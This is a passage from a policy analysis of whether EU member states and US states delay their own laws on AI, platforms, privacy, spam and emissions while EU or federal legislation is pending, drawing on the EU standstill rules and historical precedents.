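- If the Commission announces that it intends to propose or adopt an EU law on the matter, the government must wait 12 months from notification. This block excludes rules on services.
- If the Commission announces that an existing proposal already covers the matter, the government must also wait 12 months. This block includes rules on services.

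The Commission must make either announcement within the first three months. The block grows to 18 months if, while it is in force, the Council adopts a formal "position at first reading" on the EU law. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify these blocks as preventing national measures from "compromising the adoption of binding acts" at EU level.

Both blocks end early if the Commission abandons its plan or withdraws its proposal, or if the EU adopts the law. A government can also skip the standstill for urgent reasons. For services, these include protecting minors, but the circumstances must be serious and unforeseeable. A government might have met that test after the first reported suicide linked to a companion chatbot. By late 2026, after 14 American chatbot laws in six months, it would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable.

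### One draft on the calendar

Suppose a member state wants chatbot providers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Commission receives the draft on March 1, 2022, almost a year after proposing the AI Act. The table gives the earliest date the state could adopt the rule and, for comparison, the earliest date for a similar rule on a product, such as a toy with built-in AI.

| What happens by June 1, 2022 | Chatbot rule | Toy rule |
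|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | June 1, 2022 | June 1, 2022 |
| Another member state issues a detailed opinion | July 1, 2022 | September 1, 2022 |
| The Commission announces that it plans an EU law | June 1, 2022 | March 1, 2023 |
| The Commission announces that its AI Act proposal covers the matter | March 1, 2023 | March 1, 2023 |

The longest possible block would have ended on March 1, 2023, fifteen months before the EU adopted the AI Act. A first-reading position from the Council before March 2023 would have extended it to September 1, 2023, but the Council did not adopt one. It settled its negotiating line in December 2022, which does not count as a formal position, and in 2024 it approved the text that Parliament had passed.

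Amendments can restart the standstill period. If the national parliament cut the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24, the government would have to notify the rule again because it would be more restrictive.

A temporary block can lead a state to abandon a law permanently. Suppose the reporting rule costs 4 and yields benefits worth 2 a year, and the state expects the AI Act to displace it on August 1, 2024, the day the Act entered into force. If the state adopts the rule on June 1, 2022, the benefits total about 4.3 by that date, slightly more than the cost. If a nine-month block delays adoption until March 1, 2023, the benefits total only about 2.8, so the state does better to drop the rule.

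### When a government does not wait

National courts must refuse to apply a technical regulation that the government failed to notify. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 1996 in *CIA Security*, a case about a Belgian company that sold burglar alarms. Competitors claimed one of its alarms lacked the approval Belgian rules required. Belgium had never notified those rules, so the Court held that nobody could enforce them against the company.

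*Unilever Italia*, decided in 2000, extended this to laws that governments notify but adopt too soon. Italy had notified a bill on origin labels for olive oil. The Commission announced that it planned EU rules on the subject, which obliged Italy to wait 12 months, but Italy passed its law anyway. When Unilever delivered olive oil without the new labels, the buyer refused to pay. The Court held that the Italian judge should disregard the labelling law when deciding whether the buyer owed the money.

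These rulings make the standstill a stronger deterrent than the American threat to broadband grants, since a state that defies the White House may never lose any money. If a European government ignores the standstill, any company can escape the resulting law in court, so the government does all the work of passing the law and gets little of the benefit. The sanction has limits, though. In 1998 the Court ruled that a drunk driver could not escape conviction on the ground that the Netherlands had not notified its rules for breath-testing devices, because the failure had not hindered trade in the devices in that case.

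A different duty applies after the EU has adopted a directive, a type of law that member states must write into their own legislation by a deadline. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), a Belgian environmental group challenged a hazardous waste decree that a regional government had passed a year before the deadline for a new EU waste directive. The Court held that governments do not have to comply with a directive before its deadline, but until then they may not adopt measures that would seriously compromise the result it requires.

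The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly without national legislation. But many of its provisions only start to apply years after the Act entered into force, so the same reasoning should apply to them. A member state probably could not use the interval to set up a permanent licensing system that contradicted the Act.

### National AI laws while the AI Act was pending

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU took just over three years to adopt it. No member state passed a general AI law in that time. Italy passed the first in September 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*.

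Governments did pass narrower measures. In May 2021, Spain required companies to tell employee representatives how algorithms affected working conditions. In May 2023, France allowed software to analyse surveillance footage at large events, in preparation for the Paris Olympics. Spain also prepared for the EU's AI Act. It set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries apply the Act. That year, it also created a scheme for companies to try out the Act's draft requirements.

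Few governments seem to have said publicly that they were holding back on national AI rules because EU rules were pending. Germany's governing parties came close in their coalition agreement of November 2021, which backed the AI Act and called for European law to rule out biometric recognition in public places. A few weeks later, Italy imposed its own suspension of most facial recognition cameras in public places, lasting until the end of 2023. Both governments faced the same pending EU proposal, so the proposal alone can't explain why they responded differently.

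Germany's choice may not have been deference either. National governments vote on EU laws in the Council, whereas American state governments have no vote in Congress. The German government could therefore pursue a ban there. A European government that leaves a subject to the EU may be trying to get the same rule adopted for all 27 countries.

The lack of general AI laws is weak evidence of suppression for another reason. During the same three years, Colorado was the only American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, even though Congress had no serious proposal to override state laws. Most legislatures began to take AI seriously only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so European legislatures had about 18 months to pass their own laws before the EU acted.

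Since 2024, much national lawmaking on AI has put the AI Act into practice. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the Act. This is unsurprising, because member states must name supervisory authorities and set penalties. But a substantial minority do something else, so governments still saw room for their own rules.

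### Italy's AI law

Italy's cabinet approved an AI bill in April 2024, after the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act but before the Council had. The government knew the Act was coming, and the prime minister's office compared the bill with it in *Analisi del quadro normativo in materia di Intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The bill also included changes to Italian audiovisual, copyright and criminal law.

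Italy notified the bill under the 2015 Directive, and the Commission issued a detailed opinion on November 5, 2024. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission stressed that the bill needed to align with the AI Act. Italy's labelling proposals went further than the Act by requiring markers on AI-generated content generally, while the Act's transparency rules focused on manipulated content. Another law firm, ADVANT Nctm, writes in *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the Senate* that the Commission found the original bill too restrictive.

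The Commission also objected to Italy's choice of supervisors. The bill gave the main roles to two government agencies, the National Cybersecurity Agency and the Agency for Digital Italy. As Cleary Gottlieb explains, the Commission wanted fully independent authorities, like Italy's data protection regulator.

The standstill itself probably did not delay Italy's bill. A detailed opinion must arrive within three months of notification, so Italy must have notified the bill between August 5 and November 5, 2024. Even if the six-month period for products applied, the standstill would have ended by May 5, 2025, and Parliament did not finish its work until September. The EU could no longer use the 12-month blocks because it had already adopted the AI Act.

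In response to the objections, the Senate replaced the bill's own definitions of AI systems and models with references to those in the AI Act. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), known as Law 132/2025, also requires courts and officials to interpret and apply it in conformity with the AI Act. These changes narrowed Italy's freedom to diverge from the AI Act, but they were compliance with an EU law already in force rather than suppression of national lawmaking.

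Parliament kept other parts despite the Commission's objections. The two government agencies remain the supervisors, and ADVANT Nctm's *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* lists further problems that remain in the final version. Law 132/2025 limits lawyers, accountants and other professionals to using AI in a supporting role and requires them to tell clients about it. The AI Act has no such general limit. The Italian law also criminalizes spreading harmful deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

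Italy's law also empowers the government to write rules on civil liability for damage caused by AI. The Commission had proposed an EU directive on that subject in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. A standstill based on that proposal would have lapsed with the withdrawal. Italy acted later, which is consistent with the idea that national governments return to a subject when the EU drops it, but the sequence alone doesn't prove that Italy had been waiting.

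### Postponed deadlines and late authorities

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council signed the resulting regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on July 8, 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The current dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026.

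| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Member states name their main authorities | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Each member state has a scheme for testing AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
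| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

National governments helped cause the postponement. The European Parliament and Council said compliance had become harder than expected because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that they published one standard for providers of AI systems in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

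*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. By March 2026, only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). On June 17, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both types of main authority, 12 that had made partial progress and six that had named neither.

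Germany moved from partial to complete soon afterwards. Its parliament debated the necessary bill on June 11 (Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). By July 29 the Federal Network Agency had announced that it was immediately taking on its central role in implementing the AI Act (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026)).

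Denmark shows why such counts need care. The Future of Life Institute lists it as complete because a law that took effect in August 2025 named three authorities. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not named a national supervisor. Both may be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the AI Act that applied first, not the transparency rules that followed in August 2026.

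An expected postponement can't easily explain why countries missed the August 2025 deadline, because the Commission did not propose one until November. Companies had already called for a pause, which could have encouraged some governments to delay. But several governments moved ahead even after the proposal. Slovenia's law took effect in November, Finland's followed in January 2026, and the German cabinet approved its bill in February. Domestic politics probably mattered more in Germany, where the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 and an election followed in February 2025.

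Governments that were late to name their market surveillance authorities were failing to carry out a law already in force, so the delay is not suppression. The Commission can open legal proceedings against them, as it warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The delay does less harm to oversight of the most powerful models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026.

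The postponement leaves a gap in the rules for high-risk AI systems that member states can do little to fill. The AI Act already rules out most additional national restrictions, but its own duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. This combination resembles the moratorium the US Senate rejected in 2025, which would have set aside state rules without supplying federal ones. The resemblance is only partial, because the Act's outright bans apply now, the high-risk duties have a fixed starting date, and general laws on discrimination and employment still bind companies that use AI.

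The extra time will help only if the standards are completed and governments finish their preparations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the reform solved the problem of excessive demands on high-risk systems and calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". If the Act's critics win another postponement, a member state that dropped a national law in 2023 because EU rules were coming could still have neither the national law nor the EU rules in 2028.

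### Platform laws before the Digital Services Act

While the EU was preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on how online platforms deal with illegal content, France, Germany and Austria passed their own laws without waiting for it.

France notified a bill in August 2019 that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts after a complaint. In November the Commission asked France to postpone the bill because the EU was planning its own rules, the DSA. The Commission could not require a delay because the 12-month block for EU laws still at the planning stage excludes services. France passed the bill in May 2020, but a month later its Constitutional Council struck down the main duties because they endangered free expression.

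The Commission proposed the DSA on December 15, 2020. From then on, it could have imposed a 12-month standstill on newly notified platform rules that the proposal covered. France nevertheless passed new platform duties in August 2021. They resembled parts of the DSA proposal, and the French Parliament set them to expire at the end of 2023 because it expected the EU law to replace them by then. An expiry date suits a government that expects a higher-level law to replace its own but wants to protect its residents in the meantime.

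Germany had regulated social networks since 2017 and strengthened its law in June 2021, for example by giving users a way to challenge decisions about their posts. Austria passed a similar law in December 2020, the month the European Commission proposed the DSA. The Austrian law took effect in January 2021 and lasted about three years, until the DSA applied in full in February 2024. A law like the invented reporting rule, which costs 4 and brings benefits of 2 a year, would bring 6 in that time, so it would be worth passing even if the government were certain that the EU would displace it.

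Austria probably got much less from its law than that. Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European headquarters are in Ireland, challenged it. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in other member states. The Court relied on an EU law from 2000, so Austria would have had the same problem even if the EU had never proposed the DSA.

The national laws also gave the Commission a reason to act. It argued in the preamble to its DSA proposal that diverging national rules on platforms were harming the single market. A member state that legislates early can therefore hasten the EU law that will displace its own, much as state AI laws in the US have led companies to seek a federal one. EU negotiators could also draw on experience with the early laws, especially Germany's, which had been in force for three years.

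Two differences may explain why governments moved faster on platforms than on AI. Hate speech and terrorist propaganda were already prominent political issues, while AI did not become one until late 2022. The three governments also started or planned their laws before the Commission had a proposal that could trigger the standstill for services, whereas the AI Act proposal came before most national interest in regulating AI. If the second difference mattered, an early EU proposal holds back national laws more than a promise of one does.

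### What the standstill protects and what it costs

The standstill helps keep the single market from splitting into differing national rules, and it spares governments from passing laws that will soon be void. Even the short standstill lets other governments spot a barrier to trade while a draft is still easy to change. Italy's bill gained definitions that match the AI Act this way.

The longer blocks also protect negotiations over EU law. A government that has just passed its own AI law has a reason to defend it in Brussels, and 27 governments with different laws would find it harder to agree on a common text. This argument is weaker for the DSA, which the EU adopted in under two years despite the French, German and Austrian laws.

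The delay harms residents most. In the invented example of a 72-hour reporting rule, incidents would go unreported for an extra nine months, and the state might then decide the rule was no longer worth passing. The EU also loses what it could have learned from the national law, such as whether small companies could meet a 72-hour deadline.

The time limit reduces that burden. The Commission must invoke the longer blocks within three months, they normally last a year, and they lapse if it withdraws its proposal. US federal law pauses some state rules on chemicals while a federal agency assesses them, but it has no general equivalent, so state legislators waiting for Congress have no set date when the wait will end.

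However, the EU's time limit on delaying national laws applies only before it legislates. If a member state had notified the EU of a planned AI rule in March 2022, it would have had to wait until March 2023 at most. A member state that wants to impose its own duties on high-risk hiring software in 2026 has no such end date, because the AI Act's limit on national duties stays in place however often the EU postpones the Act's own duties.

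## Precedents from privacy law

American states passed laws on data breaches, spam and consumer privacy while Congress was debating federal bills on the same subjects, and the dates of those laws give little sign that the states held back. Germany's government did wait, putting off a law on employee data from late 2013 while the EU negotiated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But an earlier German government had already dropped such a law for domestic reasons, and Germany still lacked one ten years after the EU left the matter to its member states.

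### Data breach notices

A breach notification law requires companies to tell people when someone has gained unauthorized access to their personal data. California passed the first in 2002, and it took effect a year later (Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*). South Dakota and Alabama were the last two states to pass one, within a week of each other in March 2018 (Lewis Brisbois, *The United States of Data Breach Notification*, 2018). In the years between, members of Congress introduced many bills for a national rule, most of which would have displaced the state laws, but none that covered companies in general became law.

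The table lists the states' first breach laws alongside the main events in Congress. The state counts can differ by one or two, depending on whether one dates a law from its signing or its effective date.

| Years | States passing a first law | As a share of states without one | Main activity in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | 1 | 2% | First bill introduced |
| 2005–2006 | 32 | 65% | Committees in both chambers approved competing bills |
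| 2007–2008 | 11 | 65% | Senate committees approved further bills |
| 2009–2010 | 2 | 33% | The House passed a bill in December 2009 |
| 2011–2016 | 1 | 25% | A House committee approved a bill in 2015 |
| 2017–2018 | 3 | 100% | New bills followed a breach at the credit bureau Equifax |

States acted fastest in 2005 and 2006, just as congressional committees began to approve federal bills. Congress and the states were both reacting to a scandal at the data broker ChoicePoint. In February 2005, as California law required, the company told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states then asked about their own residents, and ChoicePoint notified more than 100,000 other people. Because of this shared cause, the timing is weak evidence that the federal debate encouraged state laws. It is better evidence against deference, since two-thirds of the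 remaining states passed laws while federal bills were advancing.

Only six states still had no law when adoption slowed after 2008, so the slowdown is weak evidence of a pause. The best case for deference is the period after the House passed its bill in December 2009. Mississippi acted in 2010, and no other state followed until Kentucky in 2014. Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota acted even later. New Mexico and South Dakota have two of the least professional legislatures, the kind that held back on restaurant smoking laws after a busy year in Congress.

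However, the House bill died at the end of 2010, so it can't explain why these states waited several more years. They also had little to gain from a law of their own, because a company that must notify customers in 46 states will often notify the rest as well. States that already had laws kept strengthening them. At least eight early adopters later extended theirs to biometric information, such as fingerprints.

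As Dempsey observes, the state laws now amount to a nationwide rule, although companies still have to check the differences between them. Congress has still not written such a rule, so a state that had waited for it to act would still be without one.

### Spam

California began regulating unsolicited commercial email in 1998. Its first law required senders to offer a way to opt out and to put "ADV:" in the heading of their advertisements, according to FindLaw's *California’s New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* (2003). Over the next few years, more than half the states passed laws against deceptive email while Congress rejected or ignored dozens of proposals (Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004)). Events then moved quickly in 2003:

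- In April, senators introduced the bill that became the CAN-SPAM Act.
- In July, a Senate committee sent it to the full chamber.
- On September 23, California's governor signed a much stricter law, S.B. 186, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.
- On October 22, the Senate passed the federal bill 97–0.
- On December 16, President Bush signed it, also with a start date of January 1.

California's S.B. 186 hastened the federal law that displaced it. The state law would have banned commercial email to Californians unless they had consented or already had a business relationship with the sender. *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003) recounts that marketers who had planned to comply instead lobbied Congress to speed up the federal bill.

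The CAN-SPAM Act lets companies email advertisements without permission until the recipient opts out. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2003), the act displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they ban falsity or deception. State laws that aren't specific to email also survive, including those on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

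S.B. 186 would have made it illegal for a shop to email a truthful advertisement to a Californian who had never heard of the shop. The federal act allows that email if the shop identifies itself and lets the recipient opt out. California can still punish a shop for faking the sender's address, and can prosecute it for breaking into someone else's computer to send the message.

Courts had to decide what the exception for deception covered. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that Oklahoma could not punish a travel company for minor errors in its emails, because the exception did not cover immaterial mistakes. A state legislature reading the federal bill in 2003 could have predicted that it would preempt a consent requirement, but not how much of a law against misleading headings it would leave in force.

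Expected preemption did not stop California's legislature from passing S.B. 186 in 2003, after a U.S. Senate committee had approved a competing bill. By the end of that year, more than 35 states had spam laws (Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004)). Once a federal statute took effect in January 2004, a state that declined to require consent was complying with that statute. A drop in new spam laws after 2003 would therefore not show whether states wait for Congress.

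### Consumer privacy laws

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in June 2018. The act lets residents see the data companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created a state agency to enforce it.

The next table excludes Florida's 2023 law, which mainly covers very large companies.

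| Year | States passing a first comprehensive law | Main federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | None close to passage |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | Competing Senate bills |
| 2021 | 2 | None close to passage |
| 2022 | 2 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), from June |
| 2023 | 7 | None close to passage |
| 2024 | 7 | American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), from April |
| 2025 | 0 | House Republicans drafting a bill |
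| 2026, to June | 2 or 3 | SECURE Data Act, from April |

The 2026 figure comes from the bill's supporters, who in June counted 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). That means two new states if they included Florida and three if they did not.

The jump in 2023 is weak evidence that states wait for Congress and then act in a burst when it fails. The timing fits, since the ADPPA won a House committee vote of 53–2 in July 2022 but never reached the floor, and it expired in January 2023. But its sponsors had introduced it in June, when most state legislatures had finished for the year, so it can have delayed few state bills in 2022. Two of the seven states that acted in 2023, Texas and Montana, had held no regular session in 2022. Legislators could also copy Virginia's 2021 law, which businesses found easier to accept than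 California's.

Events in 2024 are a better test because a federal proposal appeared while state legislatures were in session. The chairs of two congressional committees, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft of the APRA on April 7. Nebraska's legislature passed its privacy law four days later, Minnesota's in May and Rhode Island's in June, all without waiting for Congress to act. House leaders cancelled a committee vote on the APRA at the end of June. Agreement had broken down, particularly over state preemption and enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*.

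The only year that looks like a pause is 2025. The growing number of AI bills may have taken up legislators' time that year, and many of the states most interested in privacy had already acted. Some legislators may also have expected a federal bill, since House Republicans set up a working group on privacy that February, but there was no text to wait for. If that expectation had caused the pause, the pause should have deepened when the bill arrived in April 2026. Instead, WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported in June that Massachusetts representatives had voted 146–0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data. A House subcommittee in Washington had held a hearing on the federal bill two days before that report.

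### California's resistance to a federal ceiling

California defended its privacy law more successfully than its spam law. In July 2022, the board of the state's privacy agency voted to oppose the ADPPA because it would have stopped California from setting stronger rules. In September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as the state's law. Pelosi controlled the House schedule, and the bill did not advance.

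The ADPPA also shows how an early law can get an exemption. As Alvarez notes, both it and the APRA would have displaced only some state privacy laws. The ADPPA named two that would remain in force at least in part: Illinois's law on biometric data and Californians' right to sue after certain data breaches. A state that had waited had no law to exempt. But the exemptions followed years of lobbying and litigation over well-known laws, so a small state that hurried to pass an ordinary privacy law could not have counted on an exemption.

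The 2026 bill is less favourable to California. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) on April 22 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Unlike the earlier bipartisan bills, it would displace state privacy laws broadly (Kerry, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, 2026). Its own requirements mainly follow the framework that most states with privacy laws have adopted, according to the law firm Hunton (*House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*, 2026). Early state laws therefore shaped a federal proposal, but the more numerous moderate laws had more influence than California's strict one.

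Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because a federal ceiling would prevent the state from responding to new technologies (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objected that Republicans had written the bill without Democrats (Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*). Witnesses and lawmakers debated the bill at the subcommittee hearing on June 3 (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). The bill will expire in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. It also competes with many other proposals, as Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September (*Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, 2026).

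Some groups still ask states to wait. Citizens Against Government Waste's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026) urges them to let Congress take the lead, while acknowledging that the previous three Congresses did not pass a national law. A state that had followed this advice since the start of 2019 would have gone more than seven years without a privacy law. Alvarez writes that many state lawmakers moved quickly on AI because they had watched Congress fail on privacy. If so, the privacy bills made later federal promises less believable and made states less willing to defer to Congress on AI, even before any AI bill was pending.

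### German employee data

Germany's dispute over employee data began before the GDPR. After companies including the railway operator Deutsche Bahn and the supermarket chain Lidl secretly monitored their staff, the Bundestag added a short clause on employee data to the federal privacy law in 2009. Legislators meant it as a placeholder for a full law, according to Brink's *Die Geschichte des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2014). The government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats sent the Bundestag a full bill in December 2010.

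The European Commission proposed the GDPR on January 25, 2012, while that bill was still in committee. The German governing parties tried to finish the bill in January 2013. They proposed amendments on January 10 but took the bill off the committee's agenda on January 16. The committee rescheduled it for January 30, with a final debate planned for early February (Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection commissioners, 2013). The parties then dropped the bill.

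They abandoned the bill because of opposition at home. The state government of Baden-Württemberg attributed the decision to widespread objections (Baden-Württemberg's *Entschließung des Bundesrates zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2013)). The opposition Social Democrats credited protests by unions and works councils when the bill first left the agenda (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Koalitionsentwurf zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz gehört in den Reißwolf* (2013)). Both were opponents of the national government and had reason to present the retreat as a defeat. But the employment lawyer Frank Maschmann gave much the same account, describing the unions' attitude as "better no law than this one" (Maschmann (2013), in *Kein großer Wurf in Sicht*).

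The GDPR gave little reason to drop the bill, because Article 82 of the Commission's proposal would have let member states make their own rules on employee data within the regulation's limits. Maschmann suggested only that hopes of help from Brussels were "perhaps" the reason for the silence after January 2013.

Later that year, a new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats explicitly deferred to the EU, promising a national law in its coalition agreement only if the GDPR negotiations could not finish within a reasonable time. In March 2014 the data protection commissioners objected in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetz jetzt!* (2014) that nobody knew when the EU would adopt the GDPR, and that it would not apply until some years after adoption. They wanted a German law immediately because employers' ability to monitor staff was growing.

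The German government was still waiting in August 2015, when it told the Bundestag that it could judge which national rules would be "possible and necessary" only after the GDPR's final adoption (Bundesregierung's *Neuregelung des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2015)). This is a direct official statement that a lower-level government was postponing a law because a higher-level one was pending. It fits the definition of suppression better than most of the American evidence on AI, although the government was waiting to learn how much room the GDPR would leave for national rules and did not expect the EU to take over the subject entirely.

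The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, kept member states free to make their own rules on employee data. An editorial, *Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2016), welcomed this as a chance for German legislators to finally address the subject. In 2017 they added only a short provision, section 26, in the law that adapted German privacy rules to the GDPR. It largely carried over the 2009 placeholder and added points such as when an employee's consent is valid. The employers' federation BDA (2017) criticized even the rules on consent.

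No full law followed. In 2023, the labour and interior ministries wrote that the rules were still scattered across several laws and that courts had to fill in much of the detail (BMAS und BMI (2023)). A ministry draft became public in October 2024, and the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) called it too rigid and bureaucratic. After a change of government, the Labour Ministry began early consultations with other ministries on a bill in 2025, according to a letter from the Bavarian employers' group vbw, *Gesetzentwurf zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2025). In May 2026, vbw still named the 2024 draft in its lobbying entry as the one it wanted to stop (*Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2024)).

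If the GDPR had been the main obstacle, a full law should have followed soon after 2016. Disagreement between unions and employers stopped the bill before the government officially began waiting for the GDPR, and it has continued for a decade since the wait ended. The government probably did want to see the final European text before writing detailed rules, which was reasonable. But the wait may not have delayed a law, because the coalition might have failed to agree on one anyway. Waiting also spared the two governing parties an argument they had good reason to avoid.

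### When waiting would have made sense

In the model of acting or waiting, a state should wait only if a higher-level law is likely to displace its own law before that law has done much good. The four episodes met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Episode | Was displacement likely? | Was it near? | What lower-level governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notices | Uncertain in 2005, less likely after each failure | No | Acted |
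| Spam, late 2003 | Yes | Yes | California acted and lost most of its law |
| Consumer privacy | Possible in mid-2022 and spring 2024 | Possibly, for short periods | Most acted |
| German employee data | Only in part, since member states kept some freedom | No | Waited |

A breach law took little effort to pass because states could copy California's short text. If one year of the law's benefits outweighed that effort, a state would gain by passing it even if Congress were certain to override it after a year. The states' activity on breach laws is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a more demanding law, such as one that needs a new office to inspect frontier AI models.

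The spam episode is the only one in which a state would have saved work by waiting. California's S.B. 186 was due to take effect 100 days after its signing, the same day the federal act took effect, so Congress displaced the consent requirement before it brought any benefit. Going first also worked against California's aim by giving marketers a reason to demand a weaker federal rule. The early-mover gain in the model can therefore be negative. The federal act gave residents of states without spam laws a right to opt out, but California had wanted stronger protection for its own residents.

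California and Illinois probably benefited from passing consumer privacy laws early, since their laws received partial exemptions in the 2022 federal bill. Later states had less to gain in the negotiations, but most could copy an existing law and leave enforcement to their attorney general. As with breach notices, each failed federal bill was also a reason to think that federal law was less likely to displace state laws.

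Germany waited, although acting would have been the better choice under the model. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, just over four years after the commissioners called for an immediate law. With a cost of 5 and benefits of 2 a year, a law that started in early 2015 would have produced benefits of more than 6 by then, exceeding its cost even if the GDPR had displaced all of it. The government could not have known the date, but the commissioners had warned that it was years away. Its best argument for waiting was that the final text would help it write a better law, but this no longer applied once the text was adopted in 2016.

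## Precedents from environmental law

States passed laws on car exhaust, carbon emissions and toxic chemicals before Congress seriously considered overriding them, and these laws helped bring about federal bills. Congress has let only California set stricter car standards, and it considered a six-year suspension of state carbon markets. Since 2016, it has also barred states from adopting some new restrictions on a chemical while a federal agency studies it. That bar is the nearest American equivalent of the EU standstill, but it has applied to only 20 chemicals. None of the three cases shows much sign that many states held back because they expected a federal law.

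### Car emissions and the California waiver

In 1960 California created a board to approve emission controls for cars, and its first exhaust standards applied to 1966 models. Other states, including New York, began to consider their own rules, so carmakers might have had to build different cars for different states. They had opposed federal regulation but became willing to accept it if it was uniform. In 1965 Congress authorised national standards, which first applied to 1968 models and largely followed California's.

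Two years later, Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars. A state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, could ask the federal government to waive the ban, but only California qualified. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now decides on these requests and must grant a waiver unless it finds that California had no reasonable basis for judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or has given carmakers too little time to comply.

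Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards or remain under the federal ones, as Engel explains in *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law*. These states can't write a third set, so a carmaker never has to meet more than two.

California won this power by legislating early. In the model of acting or waiting, it gained a lot by moving early, but a state that rushed to pass a law in 1967 would have gained nothing because the cut-off date had passed more than a year earlier.

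California has not always been able to get or keep a waiver. EPA refused one for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, then granted it in 2009 after a change of president. In June 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions that cancelled three others, including the waiver for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued to restore them.

### Why companies ask for federal law

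In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian used the car laws to explain why Congress had begun to regulate air pollution in the 1960s, even though environmental groups then had little power in Washington and the industries they opposed had a lot.

In their explanation, campaigners too weak to win in Congress may still win in a few state capitals. A company that sells nationwide then has to meet strict or conflicting rules. If it can't defeat them state by state, it uses its greater influence in Washington to seek a federal law that displaces them. It may support a federal law it would have fought if no state had acted. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian found a similar pattern in the coal industry, which turned to Congress because it feared state and local limits on sulphur. They attributed the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970 instead to politicians competing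 for credit from voters.

If they are right, a state's law can prompt Congress to override it, as California's spam law did in 2003. Legislators who understood this might hold back even before anyone introduces a federal bill. But a single state has little reason to hold back, because other states' laws could prompt Congress to act anyway.

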